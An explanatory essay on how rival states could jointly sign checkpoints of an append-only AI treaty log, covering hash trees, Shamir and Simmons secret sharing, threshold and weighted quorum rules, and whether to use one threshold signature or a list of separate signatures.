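# Threshold signatures and multi-party key ceremonies for treaty log signing keys

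## What a log checkpoint is and what the holder of its signing key can do

A log checkpoint is a short signed statement that fixes the contents of a record at one moment. Engineers use checkpoints in public logs of website certificates and software releases so that outsiders can tell whether an operator has quietly altered an old entry. Governments might one day want the same assurance about AI. A treaty restricting automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could require laboratories to record their AI activity in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Somebody would regularly sign a checkpoint of that log with a secret key. Whoever held the key could deceive every other member of the treaty, so rival states would want to split it to prevent any of them from signing alone.

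### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives an unrelated one. Different inputs with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256. A reader who keeps only a document's hash can therefore check later whether a copy matches the original.

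Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The private key is a large random number that its owner keeps secret. The owner computes the public key from the private key and publishes it. Today's computers cannot feasibly compute the private key from the public key. To sign a message, the owner runs a signing algorithm on the message and the private key. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can then run a test that succeeds only if the private key produced that signature for exactly that message.

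The test shows only which key made a signature, so a signature made with a stolen key also passes. The same problem arises in research on tracking AI chips, where one method has each chip confirm its location with a private key stored inside it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies protecting that key as the main security problem, because an attacker who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

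### From four entries to a checkpoint

Take a log with four entries:

1. Laboratory P starts an automated research run on 2,000 chips.
2. Laboratory Q starts a run on 500 chips.
3. Laboratory P ends its run after 40 hours.
4. Laboratory Q ends its run after 10 hours.

The log software hashes each entry, which gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes these in pairs, and hashes the results again until one hash remains:

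h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

R₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means writing one string after another. The structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and R₄ is its root hash, a short string that depends on every word of the log. If somebody changes "40 hours" to "4 hours" in the third entry, h₃ changes, and so do h₃₄ and R₄.

A single hash of the whole file would do that too, but the tree, though more complex, makes two kinds of proof short. The first kind shows that an entry is in the log. To prove this for the third entry, the operator gives the reader that entry, h₄ and h₁₂; the reader computes h₃, then h₃₄, then the root, and compares it with R₄. In a log of a million entries, such a proof takes about twenty hashes. The second kind, a consistency proof, shows that a longer log still contains the shorter one unchanged. If the log grows to six entries, its new root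 is R₆ = H(R₄ ‖ h₅₆), where h₅₆ covers the two new entries. A reader who kept R₄ needs only h₅₆ to recompute R₆, and if the result matches, the first four entries are unchanged.

A checkpoint packages the root hash for signing. In the format that *tlog checkpoint* lays down, an open specification for logs of this type, the text has three required lines: a name for the log, the number of entries and the root hash. A signature follows. For the four-entry log it would look roughly like this:

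```
treaty-log.example/ai-research
4
(R₄, written as 44 characters)

— treaty-log.example/ai-research (signature)
```

The specification recommends a common signature scheme, Ed25519. The required lines don't include the time, so a treaty meant to establish the time as well could require it as an entry in the log.

The same specification forbids a log's operator to sign any checkpoint that is inconsistent with an earlier one, meaning that no consistency proof can connect the two. Two validly signed checkpoints that are inconsistent in this way are called conflicting checkpoints. The signing algorithm does not enforce this rule. It works on any text, so a key holder can sign a second, different R₄.

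### What a sole key holder could do

If one state stores the treaty log and holds the only signing key, it could rewrite the log's history. For example, it could change the third entry to "4 hours", recompute the tree and sign the new root as the checkpoint for size four. A reader who arrives afterwards would find a valid signature over a consistent log and have no reason to suspect a change. Someone who had saved the original checkpoint could detect it, because the two signed roots for size four would differ.

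The state could also maintain both versions and show each to a different audience. This is called a split-view or forking attack. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) describes the two usual defences: a bulletin board where the operator publicly posts every root, or a "gossip" channel, outside the operator's control, through which readers compare the roots they have received. Two different roots signed for the same period are proof of misbehaviour that any outsider can verify, but to find them, readers have to compare roots over a channel that the operator cannot tamper with. Treaty members with their own embassies and secure lines should find this easier than the phone users that *Fortress* considers.

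Even so, the proof comes only after the conflicting checkpoints have been signed, and it identifies the key that signed them but not who used it. A government confronted with the checkpoints could say that hackers had stolen the key, and the signatures could not be used to disprove that.

A key holder can also stop signing, which is simpler than either deception. This creates no false statement and no incriminating pair of signatures, and other members cannot tell a refusal from a broken machine. Meanwhile, no signed root covers the entries added since the last checkpoint, so whoever stores the log can still edit them. Research on public logs offers little help here. Kucherenko and colleagues write that such systems trust the server for "functionality" and "availability", though not for security. This means assuming that the server keeps running, which is hard to defend between rival states.

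No signing rule can detect a false or missing entry, however many states take part. If Laboratory P used 20,000 chips and recorded 2,000, the false entry hashes just as a true one would. If P never recorded the run, the tree is still complete and every proof succeeds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), similarly separates checking declared computer use from searching for undeclared use. Both tasks need evidence from outside the log, and the paper's candidates include power meters, devices that tap the traffic between chips, whistleblowers and spies. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to use a record of chip activity to guard against omissions, which they call compute accounting. A data center lists what its chips did, verifiers confirm the list (partly by re-running some of the jobs), and the operator then shows that too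 few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. This calculation needs a list that nobody can revise once verifiers start asking questions, which a signed checkpoint can provide.

### Splitting the secret

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and signs without releasing it. HSMs make the key harder to steal but do much less to prevent misuse, because whoever controls the requests to the device can have it sign a rewritten history, and the device has to be on some state's territory. Giving every state a copy of the key would be worse, because each could then forge checkpoints alone, and the signature wouldn't show which state had done it.

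The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better way to split a secret in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). If the secret is the number 5, someone can choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as y = 5 + 3x, and give three people the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the 5. One person alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Requiring three people takes a parabola instead of a line, and requiring t people takes a polynomial of degree t − 1, which t points determine. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which ensures that fewer than t points reveal nothing about the secret.

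Each point is a key share, one party's piece of a split private key, and is useless alone. A t-of-n threshold means that any t of the n parties can sign, but fewer than t cannot.

Shamir's paper recommends threshold schemes for groups of mutually suspicious people with conflicting interests who must nevertheless cooperate. Shamir observed that unanimous consent would be ideal, but it gives every member a veto, and vetoes can paralyse the group. If the group size and threshold are chosen well, a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block the action.

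Shamir illustrated his scheme with a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share of the key, and a machine that receives any three cards rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Colleagues might accept this arrangement, but rival states could not, because the machine briefly holds the whole key and whoever built it could have arranged to keep a copy. Later cryptography made the machine unnecessary by letting holders of key shares produce a signature jointly without ever assembling the key. Alternatively, each state can sign with its own key, and readers can count the signatures.

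### Where AI treaty verification stands

As of early December 2026, no AI treaty log exists, and neither Washington nor Beijing has published a scheme for verifying limits on AI. Presidents Trump and Xi ended a two-day summit in Washington in September without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). The two governments did announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, in nearly matching statements that ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. When the presidents next met, in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

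One commitment came out of Shenzhen, by the American account. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. AsiaOne's report of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describes no way for either side to check the other. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

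Plans from outside government are far more detailed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the members would not trust one another. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026 to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

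Writers disagree somewhat about how close such tools are to being ready, though nobody in this literature says they are finished. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate rules on data-center computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. That rating covers a whole system of specialised hardware, of which a signed log is a small and comparatively mature part. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, say only that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing.

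Several of these proposals include records that nobody can alter afterwards. Baker and colleagues consider AI chips that log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes hardware that issues cryptographic commitments while a state runs its computations. A commitment identifies a piece of data without revealing it. The commitments can later be used, inside a neutral data center that both sides oversee, to check whether the state has handed over the true data. A treaty log could hold such commitments in place of plain descriptions like "2,000 chips", so laboratories would reveal less.

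Proposals for joint control by several states also exist, mostly for enforcement. Baker and colleagues worry about verification devices that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Some chip designs would go further and accept new operating rules only with signatures from a quorum of states. Who should sign the log is a more modest question, but it arises from the same distrust.

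### Seven parties and one checkpoint an hour

Suppose a treaty has seven parties, each a state, or a bloc acting as one, with a seat in the signing arrangement. A and B are rival leading AI powers. Of the other five, C to G, some lean towards A, some lean towards B, and some would rather not choose. Each party runs one signer, which is the device and staff it uses to take part. Laboratories in all seven territories send entries to the log around the clock, and the signers must produce a checkpoint every hour, or 8,760 a year.

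If either A or B held the key alone, the other would have no reason to believe the checkpoints. If C held it instead, A and B could each try to bribe, threaten or hack C. Requiring all seven to sign would remove that single target, but a power cut in G, or G's refusal to sign, would then stop the log for everyone.

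## How many states must sign, and which

The treaty must specify how many signatures are required, from one to seven, and whether particular parties must always be among the signers. A quorum rule defines which sets of parties may sign, and a quorum is any set that satisfies it. The simplest quorum rule is the t-of-n threshold, whose strengths and weaknesses can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

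### Forging, blocking and signing twice

Under a t-of-n threshold, any t parties who conspire can sign a false checkpoint. Any n − t + 1 parties can block signing by refusing, because fewer than t remain. With 5-of-7, five parties can forge a checkpoint and three can block one. Raising t makes forgery harder but blocking easier.

Getting conflicting checkpoints signed can take fewer conspirators than outright forgery. Suppose whoever stores the log prepares two versions and shows them to different signers. An honest signer compares each new checkpoint with those it signed earlier, so it signs only one version. Each version needs t signatures, but there are only n parties, so at least 2t − n of them must sign both. In a 5-of-7 scheme, that means at least three. If C, D and E sign both versions, A and F can complete the quorum for one and B and G for the other, even though all four behave honestly.

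The following table compares thresholds of three and above for seven parties. The last column assumes that each party is available 95% of the time, independently of the others.

| Threshold | Conspirators needed to forge | Refusers needed to block | Smallest overlap of two quorums | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 99.999% |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 99.98% |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 99.6% |
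| 6-of-7 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 95.6% |
| 7-of-7 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 69.8% |

The overlap is also the number of parties who must sign twice to produce conflicting checkpoints. At 3-of-7 that number is zero, because A, C and D could sign one version and B, E and F the other, all in good faith. At 4-of-7, one party signing both versions is enough.

Now suppose the treaty's designers expect up to f parties to misbehave, but cannot tell in advance whether these will refuse to sign or sign twice. For signing to survive f refusals, the remaining parties must still make a quorum:

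t ≤ n − f

To rule out conflicting checkpoints, any two quorums must share at least one party that signs only once, so the overlap has to be larger than f:

2t − n ≥ f + 1

The refusal condition allows t to be n − f at most. Putting that value into the overlap condition gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to

n ≥ 3f + 1

Seven parties can thus tolerate two that misbehave, but only if t = 5. With an eighth party, the threshold would have to rise to six, and the log could still tolerate only two. The log would need ten parties to tolerate three.

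Computer scientists know this result from systems that keep copies of data on several servers, some of which may fail or give false answers. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, showed that tolerating f faulty servers takes more than 3f servers when signatures protect the data, with quorums of (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up. Unsigned data takes more than 4f, so seven servers could tolerate only one faulty server. Gnan, Kapitza and Berger (2026), in *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN*, call the rule for signed data, in the form 2f + 1 out of 3f + 1, the most widely employed in systems of this type. Cryptocurrencies face the same two faults. *Secret Quorums* (2024) describes validators that fail to respond or that approve two payments that together exceed the payer's balance.

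A treaty can guard against refusals and double signing to different degrees. If r parties may refuse and d parties may sign twice, the same steps give n ≥ 2r + d + 1. Each refuser the log must tolerate adds two to the minimum number of parties, and each double signer adds one. Seven parties can therefore tolerate two refusers and two double signers (at t = 5), or one refuser and four double signers (at t = 6).

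### Power cuts and walkouts

The success rates in the table come from the binomial formula. All seven parties are available with probability 0.95⁷, or 69.8%. Exactly six are available with probability 7 × 0.95⁶ × 0.05, or 25.7%, since any of the seven may be the missing one. Exactly five are available with probability 21 × 0.95⁵ × 0.05², or 4.1%, since 21 different pairs may be missing. Adding the first two probabilities gives 95.6% for a 6-of-7 threshold, and adding all three gives 99.6% for 5-of-7.

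Over a year of hourly checkpoints, a 7-of-7 threshold would miss about 2,643 checkpoints, 6-of-7 about 389 and 5-of-7 about 33. An isolated miss does little damage, because the next checkpoint covers the same entries, which stay open to editing for only one more hour. On these figures, 5-of-7 looks comfortable and 6-of-7 tolerable.

These figures suit power cuts and broken machines, but they badly underestimate failures caused by politics. Adams explains in *Binomial Distribution And The "k-out-of-n" Case*, a NASA guide to the formula, that the trials must be independent and equally likely to succeed, and that the formula leaves out common causes of failure. Refusals to sign will often have a common cause. Suppose A walks out for four days over a dispute and its allies C and D follow. Only four parties remain, so 5-of-7 fails for 96 hours in a row, and the year's missed checkpoints rise from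 33 to about 129. Under the independent model, A, C and D would all be absent at the same time for about one hour a year.

Technical failures can have common causes too. Sigsum, an open-source project for public logs, relies on "witnesses", organisations that check a log's checkpoints and sign them. Its first built-in policy for real use names three witnesses run by three companies. In *Named policies for Sigsum*, Rudberg (2026) identifies it as a weakness that all three companies have the same parent. Seven states that bought the same model of HSM would have a similar problem, since one flaw could disable or expose all seven signers.

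Malkhi and Reiter handle correlated failures by listing the sets of parties that might fail together, instead of counting how many parties might fail. A quorum rule is safe if no listed set contains the entire overlap of any two quorums, and it keeps working if, for every listed set, some quorum has no members in that set. Malkhi and Reiter showed that a rule with both properties exists only if no three listed sets together include every party. When the list consists of all sets of f parties, this is the requirement that n exceed 3f, as *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (2020) also notes.

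For a treaty between two rival camps, that condition is hard to meet. Suppose C and D follow A, E follows B, and F and G always act together. The seven parties then form three blocs, and no quorum rule can withstand misbehaviour by any one of them. To survive a walkout by one bloc, the rule must let the other two sign. But then F and G could sign one version of the log with A's bloc and a different version with B's. If F and G act independently, there are four blocs, and requiring signatures from any three works. The two camps then cannot sign without F or G. A treaty log that must survive a walkout by either camp therefore needs at least two uncommitted parties that nobody can compromise together, whether by bribery, threats or hacking.

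### Keeping A and B in the quorum

The plain 5-of-7 threshold has another defect, which counting refusers or double signers does not reveal. C, D, E, F and G can sign a checkpoint without A or B, the two states whose AI research the treaty mainly exists to restrain. If those five agreed on a false history, neither A nor B could prevent it. A also could not be sure that B had not secretly won over all five.

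Three changes to the rule would prevent this:

- **Six signatures.** The treaty raises the threshold to 6-of-7. Only one party can be missing, so A or B always signs.
- **One rival.** The treaty keeps five signatures but requires at least one of them to come from A or B.
- **Both rivals.** The treaty requires A, B and any three of the other five.

| Rule | Can sign without A | Who can block | Who must sign twice to create a conflict | Attempts that succeed |
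|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 5-of-7 | yes | any three | any three | 99.6% |
| Six signatures | yes | any two | any five | 95.6% |
| One rival | yes | any three, or A with B | any three | 99.4% |
| Both rivals | no | A, or B, or any three of C to G | A, B and one other | 90.1% |

The six-signature rule is the easiest to write down, but it gives the smaller parties a great deal of power, since F and G together could stop the log. The one-rival rule hardly reduces reliability, but it still allows two versions of the log to gain a quorum. If C, D and E sign both versions, A and F can complete one quorum and B and G the other, just as under the plain threshold. A and B would then each hold a valid checkpoint that the other had never seen.

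Only the both-rivals rule fully prevents conflicting checkpoints. Every quorum includes both A and B, so the rule works as long as either state refuses to sign two that conflict. Two states that distrust each other have good reason to want this rule, because each needs to rely only on itself.

The drawback is that A and B can each veto a signature. The rule also has the lowest success rate of the four, because A and B are both available only 0.95², or 90%, of the time. Improving their availability would be fairly cheap. If A and B each kept spare equipment and staff and reached 99.9% availability, the success rate would rise to 99.7%, even with the other five still at 95%. Either could still deliberately refuse to sign.

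### Building a rule that names its signers

Addition and Shamir's method are enough to split a key so that only these sets of parties can use it. For example, under the both-rivals rule, suppose the private key is 40 and all arithmetic is done as remainders after division by 97 (real keys use a prime of about 77 digits). A and B get random numbers, say 71 and 15. The third piece must then be 51, because 71 + 15 + 51 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 40.

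The piece 51 is then split 3-of-5 among the other five parties. On the parabola y = 51 + 2x + 3x², the values at x = 1 to 5 are 56, 67, 84, 10 and 39, again as remainders. C, D, E, F and G receive one value each. Any three of them can work out the parabola and recover 51, its value at x = 0, but two cannot.

If A joined with all of C to G, the six of them would know 71 and 51 but not B's piece. That piece could be any number from 0 to 96, and so could the key, so they would know nothing about the key. As with Shamir's cheque-signing machine, though, whoever chose the numbers knows the whole key, so a treaty would need another way to generate it.

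The one-rival rule is nearly as easy to implement. The key is the sum of two pieces. A and B each hold a copy of one piece, and the other is split 5-of-7 among all the parties. Any five signers can recover the split piece, but they still need A or B for the copied one.

If each party signs with its own key, nobody has to split anything, and the rule is just an instruction to the reader's software. Sigsum policies already work this way, and Rudberg gives examples that require two of three witnesses or all of a named group. In similar notation, the both-rivals rule takes three lines:

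```
group others 3 C D E F G
group treaty-rule all A B others
quorum treaty-rule
```

Such combinations seem to be rare in practice. A contributor to the Sigsum mailing list (2025) mentioned users who might require both of two witness groups, but only as a hypothetical.

### Simmons's control teams

A compartmented rule requires consent from each of several named groups. Gustavus Simmons, who invented such rules with arms control in mind, worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, Simmons (1990) treats secret sharing as a generalisation of the two-man rule for nuclear weapons, under which nobody can act on a weapon alone. He argued that real applications need more than a plain threshold, and gave a treaty as the example.

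In the example, the United States and the Soviet Union each keep a team of controllers at a site where some action needs the consent of both. Each country trusts its own controllers, though not unconditionally, so it wants at least two of them to agree before its consent counts. A plain 4-of-n threshold over all the controllers would be wrong, because four Americans could act alone. Simmons requires that the action not go ahead even if every American and one Russian agree.

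Simmons gave two constructions and preferred the one in which controllers hold less information. Each team has its own secret line in a plane, and each controller holds a point on the team's line. Any two of these points determine the line, and the point where it crosses a third, public line is the team's contribution. The two teams' contributions add up to the secret. One controller's point alone doesn't help, because it lies on many possible lines, which could cross the public line anywhere. Simmons proved that every value of the secret remains equally likely when one Russian controller joins a complete American team.

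The log could set thresholds both between states and within them. A valid signature would require A, B and three other states. A's government could split its share of the key among several officials and require two of them to sign, so that one bribed official could not commit the country. The other states would not need to know how A had divided its share.

*Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* (Simmons, 1991) gives a later example that is even closer to the problem of A and B. In a treaty between the United States and three allies, the United States keeps a veto, and the allies want assurance that at least two of them must also agree. In logical notation, this rule is "U and (two of X, Y, Z)". Simmons showed how to build such rules by splitting them into factors. The designer joins independent pieces for each "and", and makes independent splits of the same secret for each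 "or".

In principle, any sensible quorum rule can be built this way, by listing the permitted sets and splitting the key afresh for each. Simmons credits this result to Ito, Saito and Nishizeki but regards it more as a proof that it can be done than as a practical method, since the number of sets can grow exponentially. The method is clumsy even for seven parties, because the one-rival rule has 20 permitted sets of five, so A and B would hold 15 pieces each and the other parties 14 each. The construction with one copied piece gives A and B two pieces each and every other party one.

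### Weighted votes

Diplomats may find it more natural to give some states more votes. Under a weighted rule, each party has a number of votes, and any set of parties whose votes reach a target T can sign. If the votes total W, the same overlap argument shows that any two such sets share parties with at least 2T − W votes. To prevent conflicting checkpoints, this number must be larger than the combined votes of any parties that might sign twice. *Robust and Automated Reconfiguration of Byzantine Wide-Area Replication* (2026) gives a sufficient condition on the target that lets software check a proposed set of weights quickly, though some safe arrangements may fail it.

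Shamir's original paper suggested weighting a split key by giving senior people more shares. Simmons objected that the most privileged members then have the most secret information to guard, but for seven states the burden would be light. Weighted shares can also express the both-rivals rule. Suppose A and B hold three shares each, the other five states hold one each, and signing requires nine of the 11 shares. A and B can then sign with any three others, while A and all five smaller states together have only eight shares.

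Two rivals can lose their vetoes when each gains a vote. Suppose A and B each negotiate a fourth vote while the threshold stays at nine. A and the five smaller parties then have nine votes and can sign without B, and B can likewise sign without A. The smaller parties also matter less when A and B agree, because the two then need only one other signature.

Engineers use the same weights for a different purpose. In the weighted scheme that Gnan and colleagues tested, a system of seven servers that must tolerate one faulty member gives two servers four votes each and the rest one, and a quorum needs nine votes. The heavy votes go to well-connected servers so that three servers can form a quorum quickly. This makes the system less resilient, since seven servers with equal votes could tolerate two faulty ones. The researchers also tested committees, in which only some servers vote and the others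 observe. Speed matters little for an hourly checkpoint, so a treaty has no such reason to accept lower resilience.

Weighted votes cannot express every compartmented rule. In Simmons's example, two teams have four controllers each, and any action needs two controllers from each team. Americans 1 and 2 may act with Russians 1 and 2, and Americans 3 and 4 may act with Russians 3 and 4. Both groups must reach the target number of votes, so the eight controllers together must hold at least twice the target. But Americans 1, 2 and 3 may not act with Russian 1, and American 4 may not act with Russians 2, 3 and 4. Both of these groups must fall short of the target, so the same eight controllers must hold less than twice the target. No set of weights can meet both conditions, so a treaty that requires two signatures from each of two camps must name the camps in its rule.

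### Approving rules for AI chips

The most detailed discussion of quorum rules for AI agreements is about chips rather than logs. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a proposed security system that puts an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which can monitor or restrict what the chip does. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the restrictions.

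*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a quorum of states in an appendix. In the basic scheme, a small group of "approvers", mostly major states or blocs, must all sign any new set of rules before the chips will accept it. Smaller states could act together as one approver. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, such as three months, and a chip whose rules have expired locks itself. To prevent a single approver from causing all the chips to lock, a smaller fraction of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the existing rules.

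Requiring unanimity protects each approver from rules that target it, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge two drawbacks. Agreement takes longer with more approvers, which matters when AI is changing quickly. And no restriction can pass until the approver least worried about the risk accepts it.

As an alternative, they consider requiring k of n votes, where states may hold different numbers of votes. They expect major states to resist this because states with a controlling share of the votes could approve rules that throttle a type of chip used mainly by one country, perhaps to force it to share its technology. They write that a major state would therefore want at least n − k votes, enough to block new rules by itself.

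That figure is one too low. If a state holds n − k votes and withholds them, the others still have exactly k and can proceed. Blocking takes n − k + 1 votes. In the seven-party example above, nine of the 13 votes are required, so A's four votes equal n − k and A has no veto. The correction doesn't affect Aarne and Petrie's broader argument. They also give the case against vetoes, which is that a supermajority able to overrule one state might prevent a dangerous concentration of power. States might agree to that if they didn't know which of them would be overruled.

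The appendix also describes a form of double signing. All the approvers might sign a stricter set of rules while a few of them secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using those in some data centers. The chips there could not detect that newer rules exist. One approver could do this alone if a single signature can extend the rules, but if an extension takes four of seven signatures, four approvers must cheat, because all seven signed the new rules.

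Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for an extension, but with only three approvers, a majority requirement would let any two block one and make demands of the third. They also suggest having chips report which rules they are running, though a government could claim that it had lost some of its chips. Their most technical idea is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details to further research.

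### Signing a record and signing a rule

The case for a veto over chip rules does not fully apply to a log, because signing a checkpoint does not commit a state to obey anything, as signing a new rule does. For public logs, *tlog cosignature*, the specification for witnesses' signatures, defines a signature to mean only that the witness has verified that the checkpoint is consistent. B could sign a checkpoint that covers an entry from A's laboratories and still maintain that the entry is a lie. A treaty should state explicitly that signing a checkpoint does not endorse its entries, or governments will hesitate to sign checkpoints that cover entries they dispute.

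Blocking a chip rule and blocking a checkpoint also have different effects. If an approver blocks a new chip rule, the old one stays in force for a time, and the majority can extend it, so a state that fears a hostile rule is safer with a veto. If a party blocks a checkpoint, the newest entries stay open to editing, which the log exists to prevent. A party has good reason to refuse a checkpoint that contradicts an earlier one. Other parties can check that claim by running the consistency proof themselves, but they have no similar test for whether a proposed limit on AI training is fair.

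Being outvoted on a log signature also does less harm than being outvoted on a rule that disables a state's chips. Under the one-rival rule, B and four smaller parties could sign a rewritten history against A's wishes, but A could use its saved checkpoints to expose any change to older entries. A state whose chips stop working has no comparable remedy.

For hourly checkpoints, these differences favour the one-rival rule, as long as A and B regularly compare the checkpoints they hold. That rule gives no single state a veto. Changes to the signing arrangement are more like chip rules. Admitting an eighth party or lowering the threshold shifts power for years and can wait a month for agreement, so unanimity or the both-rivals rule makes more sense. A and B might still insist on both signatures every hour, because they would otherwise get proof of cheating only after it happened. A government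 that expects to be deceived may prefer to have a veto, even if its rival gets one too.

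## One joint signature or a list of separate signatures

Before anyone makes a key, the treaty's drafters must decide what a signed checkpoint will look like. Suppose they require at least five of the seven parties to sign. In one design, each party has its own key pair, and a valid checkpoint carries signatures from at least five parties. The reader's software holds all seven public keys, checks each signature and counts the valid ones. In the other design, the treaty has one public key, and each party holds a share of the matching private key. Any five parties can together produce a single threshold signature, which the reader's software checks against the treaty's public key.

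*Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) calls a list of separate signatures trivial because it is so simple, but notes that many systems rely on it, including Bitcoin payments that need several signers.

| | Separate signatures | One threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Each party makes its own key | The parties run a protocol together |
| Five signers, Ed25519 | 320 bytes | 64 bytes |
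| Five signers, ML-DSA-44 | 12,100 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| What a reader stores | Seven public keys and the quorum rule | One public key |
| When an eighth party joins | Readers need its public key | Readers change nothing |
| Ordinary HSMs | Work as sold | Usually need special firmware |
| Who signed | Anyone can see | Nobody can tell from the signature |

### Bytes, keys and devices

ML-DSA-44 is a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. *tlog cosignature* gives its signature size as 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. The table leaves out the signers' names and the eight-byte timestamp that the tlog cosignature format adds to each signature. It also assumes that the parties can split an ML-DSA key, which is much harder than splitting an Ed25519 key.

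For a treaty log, the difference in size hardly matters. Five ML-DSA-44 signatures on each of 8,760 hourly checkpoints take up about 106 megabytes a year, compared with about 21 megabytes for one joint signature on each.

Size matters more when a system sends signatures to millions of people. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026), a slide deck about a public log for software signatures, estimates that each additional signer adds about 4.6 kilobytes to a checkpoint with a larger version of ML-DSA. Size is a bigger problem for websites, which send a certificate with nearly every new connection. The IETF's draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025) still keeps several separate signatures on the log. It saves space by sending browsers some trusted tree hashes in advance, so many certificates need no signature of their own.

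Separate keys are most convenient at set-up. Each government generates its key pair at home, by whatever procedure it trusts, and publishes the public key. If one government's random number generator is faulty, only that government's signature becomes forgeable. For a joint key, rival states have to complete distributed key generation together. This protocol creates the key shares without anyone ever holding the whole key.

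The two options also need different hardware. An ordinary HSM can sign with a party's own key, but contributing to a threshold signature requires a different calculation. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) points out that standard HSM firmware does not perform this calculation. Seven states using a threshold signature might therefore have to agree on custom devices or run the calculation on general-purpose computers, which are easier to hack.

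A joint key is more convenient when the membership changes. The parties can issue new shares to a new set of members while the public key stays the same, so readers don't have to do anything. With a list, every reader must learn the new member's key, which is manageable if readers can update their software. *tlog checkpoint* requires readers to ignore signatures from keys they don't recognise, so an eighth party could start signing months before everyone had its key.

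The same convenience is a risk because a joint public key doesn't record the quorum rule. Five parties could secretly issue new shares with a threshold of three, and every reader would still accept the signatures. With a list, the rule is in the reader's software, where the signers can't change it. Readers can also apply different rules to the same checkpoint. A's government might accept only checkpoints that B has signed, while a university might accept any five signatures.

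### Who signed the false checkpoint

A plain threshold signature doesn't identify its signers. When a secret is split into points on a line, any two points recover the same number, so the number doesn't show which two were used. Threshold signing never reveals the secret, but the signature doesn't show which shares were used either.

If a false checkpoint appears under the treaty's joint key, any of 21 groups of five parties could have signed it. Each party can correctly say that the other six could have signed without its help. Investigators learn only that any three parties include at least one signer.

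If C, D and E sign conflicting checkpoints for two versions of the log, separate signatures let anyone compare the two lists and see who signed both. With a joint key, the two checkpoints prove only that at least three of the seven parties cheated, so the four honest parties are as suspect as C, D and E.

*Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* (Micali, Ohta and Reyzin, 2001) warned that this anonymity may encourage cheating. Its example was a company whose officers could sell its assets for their own benefit with a mathematical guarantee that nobody could identify them. A government would find that guarantee at least as attractive. A list of separate signatures isn't conclusive, since C can still say that somebody stole its key. But C then has to explain the theft and replace the key, and the others know whose security to examine.

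Writing the signers' names into the checkpoint before signing it jointly does not prove who signed. Suppose C, D, E, F and G sign a false history that names A, B, C, D and E as its signers. The joint signature is still valid, and A and B are blamed instead of F and G. Readers can work out from the overlap between quorums that at least three of the five named parties took part, but not which ones.

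The parties also cannot rely on the machine that combines their contributions to record who sent them. Boneh and Komlo point out that a dishonest quorum could collude with the machine's operator or delete the record later. Honest parties would have no record of their own, because the quorum would not have invited them to the signing.

### Short signatures that name their signers

Micali and colleagues designed the accountable-subgroup multisignature to be as short as one person's signature while still proving who signed. Any subgroup can sign, and the reader decides whether that subgroup is enough. Their construction uses Schnorr signatures, the family that includes Ed25519, because these can be added together.

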